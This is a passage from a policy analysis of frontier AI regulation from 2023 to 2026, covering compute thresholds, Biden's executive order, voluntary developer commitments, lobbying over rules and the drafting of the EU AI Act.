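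The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. It let Biden demand information from companies while Congress was passing almost no AI legislation. The order presented the reports as a way to verify that safe and reliable AI would remain available for national defence and critical infrastructure. A report about a model that might help someone build a weapon fits that purpose much better than a report on how automated lending affects people with irregular work. The law available to Biden may therefore have helped determine which dangers led to legal duties for companies.

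The order's introduction also warned about fraud, discrimination, disinformation and job losses, but its sections on competition, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy put no comparable new duties on companies. They mostly told agencies to study problems, issue guidance or enforce existing law. The Secretary of Labor, for example, had to publish best practices for employers. The passage most relevant to the loan applicant "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their underwriting models for bias. The order's definition of an agency excludes these regulators because they are independent, and Biden's limited authority over them may partly explain the choice of verb. The reporting rule was also formally an instruction to an official, but it told the Secretary of Commerce to "require" companies to report. In the AGORA policy tracker, *Executive Order on the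 Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the whole order as applying mainly to government.

The order's reporting section doesn't explain why the threshold was 10^26. In July, Anderljung and colleagues had used the same number as an example, and Hadfield's group had proposed a threshold just above GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 had a similar effect, because it left out existing models but was low enough for the next generation to reach. This doesn't prove that officials took the number from either proposal, since anyone looking for a round number above GPT-4 might have picked it.

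President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted less than 15 months. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above the general threshold, though companies may have privately told the government about planned training runs.

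### A first filter, and what gets through it

Heim and Koessler, then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. A government that wants a company to secure its model during training needs a trigger it can apply before training ends, which rules out counting users or testing the finished model. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company might lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods will normally produce a weaker model. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

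Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the links between the two is perfect. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error fairly reliably. Lower error usually brings better abilities, although larger models have done worse at some tasks. Better abilities may then increase the risk, depending on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself.

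Like Schuett and colleagues, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, with later tests and risk assessments determining most of the safeguards. They cite similar thresholds elsewhere, including the user threshold in the Digital Services Act and the contaminant concentrations that US environmental regulators check before studying ecological effects in detail.

They argue that most requirements in a complete set of AI laws should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring requires rules on hiring software, and privacy violations can come from a model of any size. Their case for compute thresholds therefore assumes that other laws will deal with the harms that thresholds miss.

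The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticised the thresholds in a July 2024 paper. ABC News reported that she found "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the main objection, which is that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a number fixed in law will soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler agree that this is a challenge but reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of a first filter.

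That reply works well for harmless models above the threshold but less well for dangerous models below it. Developers of models above the threshold write a report and run some tests, and the regulator can drop the remaining requirements if a model turns out to be safe. Dangerous models below the threshold never reach this second stage of testing, which would reveal the problem.

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The executive order would have let a company train that model and report it, so his objection is a better argument against a ban or a slow licensing process. State senator Scott Wiener, whose California bill also used 10^26, defended the number as a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute accepted that the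 thresholds were imprecise but thought that was a poor reason to do nothing.

Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told ABC News that the measure had emerged in good faith before Biden's order but was already starting to become obsolete. He said developers were getting more out of smaller models, and a widely used product could do considerable harm without crossing the threshold. He wanted higher standards for models with a larger effect on society. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. Governments can usually count users too, but only once a product is in use.

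Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improvements in language model algorithms have had the effect of doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler think this progress is gradual enough for regulators to respond by updating the threshold, and the order required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly.

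### Computation after training

Reasoning models made the problem more urgent. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they can often solve harder problems if they are allowed to write more. Writing these steps uses inference compute (the computation a trained model needs to respond to a user), which the training total does not include.

A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to produce one token. If Llama 3.1 405B writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much inference compute, but its training compute remains 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on D tokens takes 6ND operations, so a model's total inference compute equals its training compute once it has produced 3D tokens. For Llama this is about 47 trillion tokens across all its users.

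*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as models above it, which would threaten the whole approach of regulating by such thresholds. This effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's ability probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute until developers find methods that benefit from so much. But the paper also reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which scores kept improving as compute rose by a factor of 10,000.

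Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how people used the model. The same weights might fall below the threshold for a student who asked short questions and above it for a company that ran them for days on one problem. The developer couldn't know in advance whether the model would cross the threshold, and would lose the certainty that made compute attractive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers adding a second, lower training threshold as a possible fix.

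In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the main training run to remain decisive. They doubted that later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, would let a model skip several generations. But they cited estimates that these improvements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, the upper end of which exceeds the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements.

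Larger models can use extra inference too, and Heim and Koessler point out that some of these methods work better on them. The most capable systems will therefore probably still use a lot of training compute, and a threshold should cover them. It is more likely to miss a smaller model that, when run for a long time, can do what only the largest models could do a year or two earlier. Running models this way is starting to take less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

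### Smaller models and scattered chips

Developers can also make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this can produce comparable abilities with far less compute, and might keep a model below a threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute its original training used.

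Meta's smaller Llama models show how capable a model below the thresholds can be. Meta trained them for much longer than usual for their size and used the 405B model to improve them afterwards. Training Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. In Meta's tests, the model scored 86.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 85.4% for a January 2024 version of GPT-4. It also did better on a set of mathematics problems, with 68.0% against 64.5%, and on one of two tests of writing short programs. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator using only the European threshold would have examined GPT-4 but not Llama 3.1 70B.

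This comparison concerns general ability rather than danger, and Meta ran the tests itself. Llama 3.1 70B came out more than a year after GPT-4, so the regulator would have had time to study GPT-4, the larger model, first. But the Llama model was harder to control because Meta published its weights.

Near a threshold, the method of counting can decide whether the law applies. Meta reports 7 million chip-hours for the 70B model. If those chips ran as fast as the ones that trained the 405B model, the training used almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, well above the formula's estimate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Estimates usually include only the final large training run, whereas the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the main run, because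 others may fine-tune a model many times and would have to recalculate the total each time.

Biden's reporting rule for hardware left another gap when training was spread over several sites, because it counted each data centre separately. A company with two linked sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have had to report them, even though their combined capacity exceeded the threshold. The rule for models counted every operation, wherever it took place. But if a developer rents chips from several cloud companies, none of them can calculate the total from its own records, so the developer's figures are harder to check even when the legal duty is clear.

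### How many models the thresholds catch

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, new models would reach a threshold set at ten times the largest model's training compute in about 19 months.

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates added GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26, with the number added each year projected to rise. Clark had also predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than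 it expected.

According to the 2025 forecast, these numbers could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. Biden's threshold was meant in 2023 for the few models more powerful than any that existed. With 81 models above it, the government would have received reports on many that it already understood fairly well. Hadfield and her co-authors expected their own threshold to change as officials learned more.

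*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. It adds that tools, permissions and the setting in which people use a model can change what counts as the frontier. This is reasonable for a research report, but a developer deciding before training whether a law applies would find it much harder to use than a numerical threshold.

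Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it as algorithms improve, because a smaller training run can then produce the same capabilities. They might raise it if they learn that models of a given size are safe, or as chip prices fall, to keep smaller companies from coming under rules meant for the richest ones. If they raise it only to keep the number of reports manageable, they will stop hearing about models that are as capable as before and that many more people can afford to build.

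## 2023 and 2024: what AI developers offered, accepted and opposed

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but it doesn't measure what those models can do. To find that out before a release, a government needs access to the model, staff who know how to test it, and useful tests. In 2023 a few companies had nearly all of the access, expertise and tests, as well as the compute figures.

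Britain's experience shows that a government depends on AI developers' help to test their models. In November 2023, Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to do this testing, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its evaluations. Without such details, a tester can see that a harmful request got through but may not know which safeguard failed.

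Nobody could have offered the same help with harms spread across society. Each bank has figures only on its own applicants, so none could have told an official whether automated lending was shutting people with irregular work out of credit, and none had much reason to try. A government in a hurry could meet with OpenAI about dangerous models, but it had no obvious company to consult about lost trust in the news.

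### Microsoft asks for two licences

On 25 May 2023, nine days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Microsoft endorsed the idea in a more detailed proposal. *Governing AI* (2023) divides the technology into applications, models and data centres, and proposes new licences for the last two. To get a licence for a highly capable model, a developer might have to announce large training runs in advance, look for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts test the model before release. Data centres running such models would need their own licences, with conditions on security.

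Microsoft thought AI applications mostly needed better enforcement of existing law. For example, it said that banks can't legally discriminate by race or gender in mortgage lending, whether or not they use AI. That is true, but anti-discrimination law doesn't help an applicant whom every bank lawfully refuses because her income is irregular.

Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models would need a licence and on what conditions. It suggested starting with a compute threshold, which it called imperfect and unlikely to last, and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in its own data centres, so it was offering to help write rules for its own business. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported the fear that this would lead to regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their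 own interests.

### Promises about models that did not exist yet

Congress did not create the licence, but over the next 15 months developers made voluntary agreements with governments and with one another. Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all five listed here.

| Date | Agreement | First companies | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Mostly generative models more powerful overall than any yet released |
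| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Models that exceed the most advanced existing ones |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on testing | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | The next generation of models |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | General-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced |
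| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Each company's major new models |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments by AI developers. The companies promised to test models before major releases, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. They intended these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

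Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2. The testing commitment therefore covered no model available to the public when the companies signed. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The think tank CNAS (2023) supported regulating such models but pointed out that the limit excluded later models no better than GPT-4 and, apparently, narrower systems. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists eight companies that joined later, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia.

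In the commitments, companies agreed to test for societal risks and report on them, but the only examples given were bias, discrimination and effects on fairness. They also agreed to "prioritize research" on societal risks, a promise that would be hard to violate. One promise, to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, did bear on trust in public information. It did not cover text, so a website could have published thousands of machine-written articles without labels.

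Five days after the White House announcement, four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to develop safety tests, share information about risks and collect good practices. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the Forum defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Under a literal reading, a model would stop qualifying soon after its release, once it was itself among the most advanced. The Forum later adopted a wider definition for membership, covering general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

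In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) wrote that the new Frontier Model Forum may be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says it does not lobby, but it could still affect the law, because officials who need a test for dangerous capabilities are likely to start with the tests developers already use.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the testing institutes

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. It was unclear what they would share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Sunak said that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety, and that governments shouldn't rely on them to "mark their own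 homework", Rappler reported.

In the agreement set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments, the EU and the companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. Governments also recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after release. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and "significant societal harms". But the agreement did not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and it set no penalty for refusing. The British government later gave a firmer account in a written answer to Parliament, saying that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and that those present had committed to work with the new institute before release.

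The institute did get access to models. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), although some were open models that it could test without the developer's permission.

Companies had meanwhile begun to publish safety frameworks, in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and says how it will respond if a model has them, for instance with stronger security or limits on release. The first appeared in September 2023. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised governments that each would publish one before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agreed to define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below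 that point. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all.

This was the strongest promise in any of the agreements, but the companies largely controlled when it would apply. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. By that December, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

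The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), the agreements were not legally binding. But they let officials test the models, which Biden's reporting rule did not.

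### What OpenAI wanted from Brussels

OpenAI had been much less keen on regulation in Europe. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained records of the company's contacts with EU officials. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties. In September, two months before ChatGPT's release, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on the companies that applied AI to such uses.

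OpenAI also opposed an amendment that could have made a system high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. It wanted exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and put foundation models in a separate category, with lighter requirements for their providers than the high-risk category would have set. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions also closely matched OpenAI's wishes.

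Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, concluded that "they got what they asked for". The sequence of events fits that view but doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Larger companies wanted similar ones, and legislators had their own reasons to doubt that every general-purpose system was high-risk. Leufer also complained that OpenAI described its safety measures at length but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum, and that criticism is harder to answer.

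OpenAI's position had changed by May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models. That same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. These positions can be reconciled, because a "high-risk" label would have burdened products OpenAI was already selling. A licence for frontier models would mostly have affected future models, on which the company was already running safety tests.

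### Developers who publish their weights

A licence would have burdened some developers much more than others. OpenAI already controlled who used its models, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do. A duty to control access might therefore have been a modest expense for OpenAI but prevented a rival from publishing the weights of its best model.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of regulatory capture by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides much of the evidence on how companies lobbied over such rules. Two experts interviewed for the study mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Another described attempts to widen the act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold. In the United States, the venture capital firm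 Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One interviewee said that many elected officials took that phrase to mean any regulation of general-purpose AI.

Opponents of licensing often accused its supporters of trying to shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues question whether these accusations are sincere when they come from companies that would benefit from having no rules, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

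Companies that disagreed about legislation could all accept voluntary promises that let them decide how to comply. Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models, signed the White House, Bletchley and Seoul texts and published a safety framework. Mistral signed at Bletchley and in Seoul while opposing binding rules in Brussels.

### Expertise and influence

Officials needed the companies' knowledge but couldn't get it from a neutral source. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and in AI those experts work for dominant companies with their own interests. A meeting with them can therefore both inform and mislead an official. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange's witnesses, many of them former senior officials, mixed useful information on preventing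 crime with points that served the company.

Wei and colleagues tried to study this influence systematically by holding 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, in January and February 2024. They spoke with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good rule would not count.

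Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in ten, and control of information in nine. One expert said the voluntary commitments and Anthropic's safety framework had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry hired 85% of them.

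Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had already captured American policy. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. The licensing that Altman and Microsoft requested looks like an exception, but Congress never enacted it.

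These numbers reflect the opinions of a small group of experts and don't measure what companies achieved. The interviewers also showed people a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies tried to influence policy in many ways, but not what the law would have been without those attempts.

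Some of the legal duties imposed in 2023 resembled promises the companies had already made. In July 2023 the companies agreed to pay particular attention to five areas when testing their models: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Three months later, Biden's executive order made companies report any tests they had run in areas much like the first four. That list did not include bias, although the order gave federal agencies other work on discrimination. The companies had also promised in July to protect their model weights, and the order required them to report how they did so.

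The resemblance between the commitments and the order is strong evidence that they were connected, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. The same administration produced both, and may have asked companies to promise what it already planned to require. The companies also didn't get everything they had publicly requested, since the order didn't require licences.

Developers' influence is easier to see in how light the duties were than in the choice to regulate models. Three of the experts said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose systems. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had argued for this in Brussels in 2022, as had IBM before the Senate in 2023. If the industry had got its way, regulation might have applied only to businesses that use AI, such as banks, and not to the models themselves. Once governments wanted rules for models, developers' cooperation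 made the rules much easier to write and kept many of them close to what the largest developers were already doing.

### What became of the promises

Britain still relied on voluntary access in the summer of 2026. On 8 July, Parliament heard that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the AI Security Institute recent core frontier models before release, and that legislation might eventually follow, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The voluntary arrangement can leave open whether the institute should test only the model or also an agent built on it, with its tools and passwords, but a law would have to settle this.

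The American institute has survived under other names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department that is supposed to be independent. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about that independence. Developers share unreleased models with such a body partly because they expect a technical judgment, and they may become more cautious if they suspect that politics influences it.

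The companies' own frameworks have proved easy to change. Over two years, each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The article, which advocates binding law, does not list the changes. One change was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described incentives of this kind in 2019, and one company's promise does little to change them.

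Governments have continued to accept promises from companies anyway. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that AI developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards. Outside auditors could answer Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework better than the frameworks did, depending on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish what they find.

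The three leading developers have also each published a blueprint for federal law. ARI argues that no existing law or proposal, including these blueprints, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It wants the government to set the standards, and models to pass tests before they reach the public. ARI would still focus federal rules on frontier models and severe dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and leave states free to legislate on AI's other effects.

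## 2021 to 2026: the EU AI Act moves from uses to models

The European Union was already negotiating a binding AI law when developers began making their promises. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, then had to agree on the text. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromises. The successive drafts show when duties moved from uses of AI to models, and what became of the rules on harms to society.

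### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for high-risk ones such as credit scoring, and required transparency for some others. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024). Companies that supplied pre-trained models only had to cooperate "as appropriate" with the businesses that built systems on them. The Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, such as programs that classify images.

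General-purpose models have no single intended use, and successive presidencies handled this problem differently. In November 2021 Slovenia's draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. In June 2022 France's draft added a new title for general-purpose systems and extended some of the high-risk duties to their providers, if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. OpenAI lobbied against this approach that summer.

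The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, but Kutterer dates the text to 22 November. The text kept the French approach and left the details to a later Commission decision, which avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed. Developers could easily escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses, such as credit decisions, in their terms.

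European lawmakers had already been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released. But until the end of 2022, every duty they considered still depended on a high-risk use.

### Parliament puts duties on the model

Parliament adopted its position later, on 14 June 2023, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. Under it, developers of foundation models would have had duties even before anyone built the models into a product. They would have had to look for ways their models could foreseeably damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or harm the environment, democracy or the rule of law, and then reduce those risks. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they couldn't remove. Developers of generative models would have had the further duty of designing them not to produce illegal content.

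According to one of Parliament's advisers, members wanted to look at the whole chain from developer to user, so that someone would deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever the model's final use (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024).

These duties applied to every foundation model, with no compute threshold. Parliament's text also made developers responsible for harms to democracy, which counts against the explanation that lawmakers turned to dangerous capabilities because nobody could be made responsible for harms to society. It was much less clear how a developer would discover, before release, that its model would weaken the rule of law.

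In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) gave an economic argument for starting with the developer, which he called the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. A developer can fix a security flaw in its model once, while a thousand customers would each have to work around it. Hacker cited an estimate that complying with rules of this kind would add about 1% to the cost of developing a fairly advanced model. His argument is strong for defects in the model itself, but it doesn't apply when a bank refuses an applicant because of the bank's own lending policy.

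### Governments and companies ask for codes of conduct

Once Parliament and the Council began negotiating, the main question was whether developers should have binding duties at all. In a paper sent to negotiators in October, Google (2023) asked for rules on general-purpose AI only where it served high-risk applications. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice written with industry. It opposed a planned tier for general-purpose systems "at scale" and said compute and user numbers were unsuitable thresholds.

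France, Germany and Italy pressed the Spanish presidency to replace the rules on models with codes of conduct. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that France and Germany feared for two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators settled the issue within the first 22 hours of the final talks, which began on 6 December 2023. According to Agence Europe, Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, while negotiators kept the codes as a way for developers to comply with the law.

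The EU imposed duties on models and adopted a compute threshold, although Google had asked for rules on uses and no threshold, and three of the largest member states had opposed binding rules. This is evidence against the idea that Europe chose to regulate models because developers made it easy. Developers and their allies did win a large role in deciding what the duties would mean in practice, because the code would have to spell them out.

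### How 10^26 became 10^25

Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. Kutterer notes that compute entered the debate late. She traces the idea to AI governance researchers and to the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which used 10^26 as an example.

The Spanish presidency's compromise of 28 November used the same number. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set out two triggers for the stricter duties, either of which would have been enough. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and to have a significant effect on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

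By the end of the talks the compute threshold had fallen to 10^25. Hacker's estimates, made two days after the deal, show how much depended on the exponent:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | None publicly known |
| 10^25 | GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others |
| 10^24 | Also GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard |

The threshold of 10^25 covered the leading model and few others. Deutsch reported that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered most of the well-known chatbots of the time, which Hacker wanted because he thought they already carried systemic risks. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known models at first.

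The European Commission described the aim in similar terms in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, which says the threshold should capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. It put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros and the number of companies building them at "a handful". The act's preamble sets a more ambitious standard in *Recital 111*, which says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

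Picking out the leading models of 2023 is much easier than predicting risk. Kutterer points out that the 2023 paper proposed its compute threshold as a sign of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", while the act refers to "high impact capabilities". It is unclear whether these are the same thing, or why the act's threshold should be a tenth of the paper's.

European companies also reached the threshold sooner than some officials expected. On the night of the deal, Spain's state secretary Carme Artigas said Mistral would probably not have to meet the rules for now, because it was still at the research stage. By March 2024, Clark guessed that Mistral's newest model had cost more than $10 million to train, roughly his estimate of the cost of 10^25 FLOP.

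The user threshold lost its automatic effect in the final act, where the number of business users is only one factor the Commission may consider when deciding whether to add a model to the strict category. A state can count registered business users about as easily as it can count training operations, and negotiators had a draft that counted both, so legibility can't explain why only compute kept its automatic role. One practical reason may be that nobody can count a model's users before its release.

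### What the final act requires

Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the duties on models began on 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's questions and answers, these duties concern the model regardless of its eventual use. The 2021 proposal had instead based duties on how AI was used.

The act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must:

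- document how it built and tested the model, and show this to the authorities on request;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for respecting copyright;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission raised the indicative compute threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 FLOP in its draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final ones. A developer that shrinks or distils a model above that threshold must take the original model's compute into account, so it can't avoid the threshold simply by copying a large model into a small one.

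Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from attack, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The presidency's November draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final act requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk, and Hacker called the remaining rules for other models "toothless".

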